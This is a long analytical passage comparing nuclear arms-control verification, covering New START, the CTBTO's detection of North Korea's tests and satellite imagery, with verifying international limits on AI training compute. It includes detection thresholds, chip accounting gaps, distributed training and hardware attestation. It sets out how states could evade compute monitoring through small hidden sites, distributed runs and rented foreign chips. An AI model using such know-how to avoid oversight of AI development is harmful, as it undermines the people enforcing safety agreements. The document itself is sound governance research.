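Missile silos have the first four properties. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). Digging one produces roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which the builders have to pile up somewhere. Silos also look much alike across countries, so analysts can recognise them even in a country that has built few before. Within two months in 2021, several groups of private analysts reported that China was building hundreds of new silos in its northern deserts, though American intelligence probably knew about many of them already.

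Submarines and bombers move around, but they come from a few well-known factories and return to a few bases. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to count, even for inspectors. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a base had one hour to lock down after the other side announced an inspection. American inspectors found that Russia could often drive the launchers out within that hour.

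Remote monitoring is least able to replace inspectors when the task is counting warheads. A missile can carry several under its nose cone, and it looks the same from outside whether it holds one or three. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Loading those 200 fully would double the total to 800, but satellite images would still show 400 silos. Satellites might photograph the cranes and trucks used to load the warheads, but crews also use these for maintenance.

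| Activity | What outsiders can observe | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Building a silo | Excavation and heavy equipment | Whether the finished silo holds a missile |
| Moving a mobile launcher | The launcher, when it is in the open | How many others are under cover |
| Adding warheads to a missile | Cranes and support vehicles | How many warheads are under the nose cone |
| Storing warheads | Bunkers and rows of fences | What is in the bunkers |
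| Testing a bomb underground | Seismic waves, and sometimes radioactive gas | The explosive yield and, for a small test, whether it was nuclear |

Large data centres are as fixed and conspicuous as silos, but they do not have a single recognisable purpose.

### Rules that protected the satellites

A state can photograph another from orbit without permission, but the other state can jam the sensors or put a roof over a building site. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this in two 1972 agreements, one limiting missile defences and the other limiting launchers for long-range missiles. Both provided for verification by national technical means, which are a state's own methods of collecting information remotely, such as satellites and signals interception. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's use of these or to impede verification by deliberate concealment.

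Morić and Korda trace this rule from 1972 to Article X of New START, which contains a similar version. The two governments never defined exactly which systems it covered, because doing so would have revealed their methods.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreements limited launchers because satellites could count them. The US Senate never ratified a second agreement on long-range weapons, signed in 1979, but both countries observed it without inspectors until 1986. The satellites worked under favourable conditions, though, because each government limited how much it concealed.

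Later treaties covered more than satellites could count, so they needed more help from the monitored side. Baker notes that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles first, then of long-range missiles. By 1991, inspections were a regular feature of arms control agreements, according to *Verification Technologies* (1991), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress.

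Negotiators also used counting rules to avoid questions they could not answer from outside. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The rule made the total easier to verify but less accurate. Other procedures made satellite monitoring easier. For example, a country that eliminated a bomber had to cut up the fuselage and leave the pieces in the open for at least 60 days.

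### One limit, with and without cooperation

New START came into force in 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

Up to ten of these inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads to their targets, were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles by the bumps they made under a cover. If a country had 400 missiles and understated the load on 40 of them, ten random checks would expose at least one false declaration about two thirds of the time. If it had understated the load on only four, the chance would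 be about 10%. The risk of exposure might therefore deter large-scale lying, but it would hardly deter a country from hiding a few extra warheads.

The United States and Russia both declared that they had met New START's limits when these took effect in February 2018, as Kristensen (2018) reported in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*. In 2020 they agreed to suspend inspections because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia continued to supply data, which in 2021 showed that it had over 100 more deployed warheads than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year*. The United States could still learn of a large change from Russia's own figures, but it could no longer check them on site.

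In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. In its annual report on 2022, the State Department wrote that it was "unable to make a determination that Russia remained in compliance throughout 2022". Its two reasons, quoted in the Washington Times (2023), were Russia's closeness to the limit and the "inability to spot-check" its declarations. The department still thought Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of the year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department said any earlier excess was not militarily significant.

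On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own information in response. The State Department found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of 1 July 2023, but warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

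In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the U.S. State Department expressed "high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity" above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. It called the possible excess a serious concern and could not certify compliance. NTI, an American non-profit, notes that the department could not confirm in three consecutive reports that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, although it detected no breakout.

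The loss of cooperation affected some of these judgements more than others. American officials remained confident that they would have noticed a large build-up, even after four years without inspections and almost two without Russian data. But they could no longer certify that Russia was complying with the warhead limit once inspections had lapsed and its total was close to the limit, even while Russia was still sending data. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, so two more would have put it over the limit. The State Department conceded that some uncertainty about 2024 would have remained even with data and inspections.

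Morić and Korda argue from the 2024 finding that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after inspections end, without the parties' cooperation. This is probably right for missiles and launchers, though outsiders cannot check the classified evidence behind the finding. The American analysts also benefited from earlier cooperation. Russia had given them the coordinates of its bases and more than a decade of figures, so they knew where to look and what was normal. A monitor that had never received a baseline declaration would have much less information to work with.

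The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not formally reply. On 17 February, a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no agreement to keep observing the limits, according to RFE/RL. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would stay within them for as long as the United States did, CBS News reported. There was still no replacement treaty in October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That aim sets no limit that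 anyone could verify.

Outside estimates of Russia's arsenal cannot establish whether it is still within the old treaty limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. SIPRI put the number at 1,796 in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because SIPRI does not follow the treaty's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead. Independent analysts also have to assume how many warheads each missile carries, because satellites do not show this.

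The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Loading that many would require repeated work at silos and ports, so American intelligence would probably notice the increase but have trouble counting the added warheads exactly.

### Six explosions in North Korea

An underground nuclear test is easier to detect than an extra warhead because it shakes the ground in other countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its supporters still pay for a network of about 300 monitoring stations, run by a preparatory body, the CTBTO. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater sound or very low-pitched sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

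North Korea has not signed the treaty, and it conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first explosion, on 9 October 2006, was smaller than one kiloton, the limit for reliable detection that American officials had discussed in 1963. The network was only about 60% operational, but 22 stations detected the explosion, including one in South America. Governments received an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude in less than two hours, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*.

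North Korea's nuclear tests had magnitudes of 4.1 in 2006 and 4.52 in 2009, according to Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test* (2009). The number of stations detecting each test rose to 61 in 2009 and 96 in 2013, partly because the CTBTO had more stations running and partly because the 2013 explosion was larger. The first test of 2016 was similar in magnitude to the 2013 test. More than 100 stations recorded the last test, on 3 September 2017, according to WBGO (2017), an American radio station. The CTBTO measured its magnitude at 6.1 and the US Geological Survey at 6.3. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a rise from 4.1 to 6.1 means about a hundred times as much ground movement. One station detected all six tests.

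Estimating explosive yield from seismic magnitude is much less precise. The same bomb shakes hard rock more than soft rock, and analysts may not know the rock type or the depth of the explosion. *North Korea's first nuclear test*, from Johnston's Archive, gives a fivefold range for the 2006 explosion, from 0.2 to 1 kiloton.

The low yield also raised doubts about whether the 2006 explosion was nuclear. Other countries' first tests had ranged from about 9 to 60 kilotons, according to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*. The shape of a seismic signal can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but it cannot reliably distinguish a small nuclear bomb from several hundred tonnes of ordinary explosive in a tunnel. Analysts need radioactive material from the blast to tell those two apart.

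In 2006, the United States found radioactive debris in air samples collected two days after the test. On 21 and 25 October, a CTBTO station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, measured more xenon-133 than usual. This gas can seep out through rock, but the air also contains some from other sources. Analysts used weather data to trace the gas and found the readings consistent with a release from the test site. Only ten of the 40 planned stations for detecting such gases were running at the time.

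In 2009 the network detected no radioactive gas. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea had contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material. It also considers the possibility that the explosion was a conventional one designed to imitate a nuclear test. That would probably have taken thousands of tonnes of explosives, so a nuclear test is much more likely, but the seismic data could not rule out a conventional explosion. An explosion as large as the one in 2017 would be very hard to fake. After the 2013 test, the network did detect radioactivity consistent with a nuclear explosion, but only about two months later, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test*.

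Detecting all six of North Korea's tests does not establish the probability of detecting a test that a state wants to hide. North Korea wanted others to believe in its tests, so it announced them and gave six days' notice of the first. A secret tester could choose a smaller device or softer rock.

The network also needs other governments to cooperate, even if the state it is watching does not, because they host the stations and pay for them. If the treaty were in force, its members could send inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. In 2006 the seismic data narrowed the location of North Korea's test to a smaller area than that. But nobody could order an inspection because the treaty was not in force, and even if it had been, the inspectors would have needed North Korea to let them in.

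### What private satellites add

Commercial satellites have made some of this monitoring available to people outside spy agencies. Companies sell photographs in which each pixel covers a 30-centimetre square of ground. The best American government satellites can capture detail at least three times finer, as became public when President Donald Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian launch in 2019. Governments seldom want to reveal such pictures, but commercial images can be shared with allies, the press or the accused state, so more people can check an accusation.

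Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare two radar passes to detect tracks that vehicles left in between, as they did near a Russian base at Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Detecting short operations requires frequent passes. One study estimated that loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites have to pass more often than that to be likely to detect it. However, orbits are predictable, so a crew can plan around gaps in coverage.

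Commercial images still lack important detail. In one photograph of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. A small fin distinguishes nuclear-capable American B-52 bombers from the others, but it is only about one pixel long in such images. Better cameras may solve both problems, but they will not show what is under a bunker roof. Similarly, images of vehicles at the tunnels in Isfahan could not show whether Iran was moving its uranium.

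Morić and Korda therefore propose what they call cooperative technical means, in which the monitored state makes its weapons easier to observe from space. It would open a chosen silo when a satellite passed overhead and paint codes on its bombers. It would also take the cover off a missile's front section so that the other side could count the re-entry vehicles. The count would give an upper limit on the number of warheads, because a satellite could not distinguish a warhead from a decoy. At storage sites, the state could lay metal chains across the access roads, and radar would show if a truck had moved them.

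They expect such a system eventually to approach the confidence that New START provided. That seems plausible for launchers but less so for stored warheads, since a few could still leave a bunker unnoticed. The proposal removes foreign inspectors but still requires cooperation, because someone on the base has to open the silo. Like managed access, though, it might make a refusal more informative, since opening a silo door for a satellite exposes far less than admitting a foreign team.

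One plan for using satellites to check for stored warheads would still begin with inspectors visiting sites that the host had declared free of nuclear weapons. Satellites would then monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries. Researchers rehearsed such a visit in March 2023 at a former air-defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, which the Swiss armed forces provided, according to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

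## How much AI computing can be found without a state's help?

Like missile silos, major AI data centres are large, fixed and slow to build, which is partly why proposed AI agreements tend to limit computing. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it handles a huge set of examples well, and specialised chips do the arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs is a rough measure of the size of a training run. That total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how much of that speed the training uses, and how long the run lasts. Outsiders who cannot observe a model's abilities or its developer's plans may still be able to count chips, because only a few companies make them and they need a lot of electricity.

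Some laws already use such limits. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a California law covers developers who exceed 10²⁶. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI and has proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Without the state's help, a monitor would have to check such limits from outside, starting with the buildings.

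### Heat, power and paperwork

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so some of the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps large AI data centres, looks for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Construction is also easy to follow, because free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

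Epoch's analysts then estimate how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building gave almost the same figure. They divide the power by what one chip and its supporting equipment consume to get an approximate number of chips. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same performance.

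Epoch's estimates of computing power draw should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the site would usually draw between 71 and 140 MW. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers.

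Epoch also relies on paperwork that a secretive state would not publish. American developers need air-quality permits for their generators, and the applications often include blueprints, list planned buildings and name the owner. Without these documents, analysts depend much more on the images, which sometimes reveal little. For example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

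Intelligence agencies can look for other traces, such as orders for chips and electrical equipment, or AI researchers who change employers. These can point to a site that nobody has photographed. But neither purchases nor cooling towers show what the chips are computing. Epoch often cannot establish which company uses a data centre, let alone whether that company is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

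### Checking public claims from above

Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number and type of chips and the power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the images cannot show chips, but argues that they can be used to check claims about construction and to make rough estimates of capacity.

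It tests this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on the 100 MW site, which would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed the groundwork. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By August it had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

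Aerial photographs revealed that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had breached a legal limit on gas turbines. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but in April 2025 photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It later received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

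Residents could prove this violation without xAI's help because the rule set a numerical limit and the turbines stood outdoors. A limit on training would also be numerical, but the chips would be indoors. A foreign state could have refused permission for the flight, but could not have stopped a satellite from passing overhead.

In both cases, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or monitoring what happens in them after construction. Heat-sensing satellites may help with the monitoring. The British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to pick out warm roofs and cooling equipment.

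### The smallest site that satellites can find

*Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Governments have to stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the agreement's control, find any chips already outside it, and keep controlled chips from leaving it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips determines how low a limit governments can enforce. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, however few there are, but smaller hidden sites leave fainter signs.

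One analysis starts from estimates that companies had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips and that outsiders could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to an owner. It puts the share with a known location at only 15%.

Epoch's newer figures are much higher. Its database of AI data centres covered little more than a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 44% of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are still in the United States, and Epoch learns of many from company announcements and the news, so the 46% does not measure how much anyone could find in a country that kept its data centres out of the news.

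Koopmanschap and Barten then assess which methods would work on sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody is trying to hide, followed by their ratings for an actively concealed site where those differ.

| Method | What it needs | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No permission | Works; partly if hidden | Works; fails if hidden | Fails | Fails |
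| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | Works; partly if hidden | Works; fails if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from the utility | Works; partly if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Partly works; fails if hidden | Fails |

Satellites are the only one of the three methods that a hostile state cannot veto. In this assessment, they reliably detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (around 10 MW), as long as the owner is not hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that with active concealment, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site of 100,000 difficult to hide.

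### How solid is the 10-megawatt figure?

The figure rests partly on an argument about cooling. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would be unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. An installation of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

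The other support is a single test by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

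Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture. To use invented numbers, if a country has two million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts would have 2,000 false leads to check. They would also have to check the real data centres it finds, since many have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023. Cryptocurrency mines can draw as much power, and the United States alone had 137 identified mining sites.

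Organisations that map data centres are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI says that its database may be missing many sites below 100 MW. These limits suggest that although an analyst can recognise a 10 MW data centre, a search cannot be relied on to find one.

Converting megawatts to chips works well for now. Epoch AI's power and computing figures for the four most power-hungry sites in its data imply that 10 MW supports between about 7,900 and 12,400 H100-equivalents. But newer chips do more work for the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. That would raise the computing supported by 10 MW from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 22,900. Even if satellites continued to detect every site above 10 MW, the largest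 site they could miss would have more computing every year.

### What 10,000 chips can train

To compare this detection limit with a legal limit on training, a monitor has to convert chips into FLOP. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that speed. (MIRI's draft treaty credits an H100 with almost exactly 10¹⁵.) Ten thousand chips running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would then perform

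10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A site only just large enough for satellites to recognise reliably could therefore train a model on GPT-4's scale in one season. The same assumptions give the time other sites would need to reach the limits in law and in MIRI's proposal.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
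|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A thousand chips would pass MIRI's limit in 29 days, at a site that satellites probably could not distinguish from a supermarket. Even a hundred could do it within a year. These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Many developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, so the times could be half as long.

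Satellites are much more useful when the limit is high. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four with numerical limits would ban training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 79,000 chips, which draw roughly 80 MW. Hiding that many chips would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

However, governments may not be able to keep the limit high. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so an agreement meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to lower its limit over time. The limit could eventually become too low for satellites to detect violations, even if they can detect them at first.

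Whether finding a data centre reveals a violation also depends on what the agreement allows. One reader who replied to Koopmanschap and Barten pointed out that some campaigners for a pause would stop research but let companies keep running existing models. Large data centres would then remain legal, so a photograph of one could not prove a violation. Someone would have to check what the chips inside were doing, which takes much more help from the host.

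### Counting chips as they leave the factory

A monitor can try to count chips before they enter a country instead of searching for them there. If manufacturers abroad disclose how many chips they sold and to whom, the monitor has a total that does not depend on the host's cooperation. UNSCOM did something similar when it compared foreign suppliers' records of growth medium with what Iraq could account for.

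Epoch AI attempts this accounting with public information, and must estimate much of what a manufacturer would know exactly. According to Epoch AI, around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration makes the accounting easier, because the purchases of a few American companies make up most of the total.

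The accounts are much weaker for the chips that matter most to a monitor. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that outsiders could trace many, leaving around a million. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because on the assumptions above, a million chips could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 150 times the estimate for GPT-4. More company disclosures would help, but a 5% error in the total of 20.2 million is also about a million chips. Nuclear inspectors face similar measurement errors, although they can usually weigh the material again.

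Chips that a state already holds are also hard to count. Epoch's ownership data are less complete for the years before 2023, and an owner can resell chips after the manufacturer has recorded the sale. For China, Epoch relies mainly on Nvidia's disclosures and revenue from chips designed for the Chinese market, and it does not explicitly model the number of smuggled chips. Accounting that began when an agreement came into force could track new deliveries quite well but leave the size of the existing stock in doubt.

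Chips that a state makes for itself are even harder to count. Epoch's data include chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, but Huawei answers to the government that a monitor would be checking. If Beijing told Huawei to keep its production figures secret, foreign analysts could try to estimate output from the machines and materials that Chinese factories import. This indirect method would add another source of error. Pressure from suppliers, such as a threat to withhold chips, would also be less effective against a state with its own factories.

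Even a perfect record of chip sales would not identify who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. The same is true of some Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are faster than the H100. American law allows these rentals. A monitor that counted only the chips on Chinese territory would miss the rented ones, and satellite images of the data centre in Japan would not show that the customer was Chinese.

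A monitor may still be able to get information about rented chips, because the country where they are located may be willing to help even if the customer's government is not. The best evidence about a state's computing may then be in another state's records, much as with North Korean cargo in foreign ports.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally keep their chips in one place because the chips exchange data constantly during training, over connections thousands of times faster than a household internet line. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data. The detection limits above apply to single sites, so using these methods to spread training across sites could weaken them.

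Linking large data centres would do little to hide them. Rahman cites a study that considered connecting 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The centres would draw 10 GW in total, or about 435 MW each, so satellites could probably find every one. But the images would not show that all 23 were training the same model, and inspectors who applied a limit to each site separately would underestimate the size of the run.

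Spreading the work over small sites is a more serious problem for detection. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed the legal limits using only sites too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply for the largest runs. The simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and nobody has yet trained a model this way at the largest scale it covers.

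MIRI's own draft treaty left room for this, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges. The draft required any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is harmless on its own. The draft also counted clusters working together as one, so it banned distributed training above the limit. But an inspector who found a small cluster would have to prove that it was working with others, and the owner could deny it.

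MIRI now also proposes to require registration above a certain amount of chip memory, because large models need a lot of it. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. It also expects secret runs to be harder to hide if governments locate and track most existing chips when the treaty begins, protect whistleblowers, and allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a run secret with all of these measures in place.

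That confidence seems reasonable for the largest runs in a country that cooperates. MIRI expects them to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. A run just above a low limit would involve far fewer sites and fewer people who could reveal it. The measures also rely heavily on the state where the chips are. Only that state can provide a full first count of its chips or open a building to inspectors. A technician who reports a secret government project also takes a much greater risk than one who reports a private company. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have gone unused, which is a discouraging precedent.

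## What would verifying a training agreement require from the state being checked?

Outsiders can find many large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but they cannot tell from a photograph of the roof whether the chips are training a new model. To check a limit on training, a monitor needs records from inside the building and a way to test whether they are true. The state that controls the building can withhold both. Researchers have designed ways for hostile governments to verify a training run, but these designs reduce the need for trust much more than the need for cooperation.

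### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, divide the job into four tasks. They deal only with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months. A monitor has to establish that:

- the state really did the work it declared, with the models, data and code it reported;
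- this work followed the rules, since an honest declaration can describe a forbidden run;
- the declared chips did no other large job;
- the state has no undeclared cluster big enough to break the agreement.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation the monitor is least likely to catch. Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of catching any violation at a declared data centre, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster. The state would build the hidden cluster, so better equipment in the declared data centres would not help. Satellites are unreliable at detecting sites below about 10 MW, so even perfect monitoring of declared chips could miss violations at small hidden sites.

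### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Most of these layers require something from the host.

| Layer | Declarations | Physical access | Equipment in the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into the chips | Yes | Random checks for tampering | None, or new chips if the old ones are insecure |
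| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals, plus recomputation of samples | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate computers for the recomputation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes, so that staff can spot false ones | Regular meetings with staff | None |
| Interviews | Yes, to compare with the answers | Meetings with staff | None |
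| National intelligence | Useful but not essential | None | None |

Features built into the chips could give the most detailed evidence. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, and this software can keep a signed log of what the chip does. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a monitor run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic.

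Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also have to worry about chips from suppliers it does not trust.

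Separate devices avoid much of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and both sides can examine them. However, taps that copied all traffic between chips would require changing networking parts that manufacturers often package with the chips. Sensors are simpler, but analysts have to infer what a chip was doing from its power use or heat, so measurement error can hide small violations.

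Interviewing staff is a cheaper way to gather evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and any of them might notice a false declaration. But a secret project could use far fewer people and watch them closely, and automation may reduce the number further. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder to silence staff than it was in Iraq, where escorts filmed the interviews.

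Only national intelligence can work without the host's permission, and other governments often cannot check its findings. The "remote monitoring" in arms control agreements usually depends on the host. Examples in AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, include the IAEA's cameras and seals, which inspectors install at declared sites. AMC Insights found that international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of AI computing, with on-site inspections as a backup.

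Declarations alone are not enough to verify a training agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that existing rules in Europe, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and warns that such reporting does not replace outside verification.

### Following one declared run

Suppose a state declares that it will train a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. At the speeds assumed in the earlier calculations, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A monitor could check it in six steps.

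1. The state registers its chips by serial number and location. Inspectors compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and visit a random sample of chips to see whether any have moved.
2. During the run, the state saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code it used in between. A device turns each record into a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The monitor receives only the hashes, so the state keeps its secrets but cannot rewrite its records unnoticed.
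3. The monitor picks pieces of the run at random after it has received the hashes, and the state must produce the matching records.
4. Trusted computers start from a saved copy of the model, repeat the recorded training and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy.
5. The monitor compares the declared work with measurements of power use and network traffic, to see whether the chips had time for anything else.
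6. The two sides investigate discrepancies, using logs, interviews and further samples.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, gives the most detailed design for these steps. A tap on the connection to each group of servers hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to both sides. The state recalculates the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else. For the recomputation, the state, the monitor and a third party each supply computers they trust. All three sets receive the same records inside a sealed facility at the data centre, and no result leaves until their answers agree.

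This process can fail in three ways. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the state has failed the challenge. If the recomputation gives a different result, the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have failed. If the trusted computers disagree with each other, there is no result to report, and the disagreement needs investigating.

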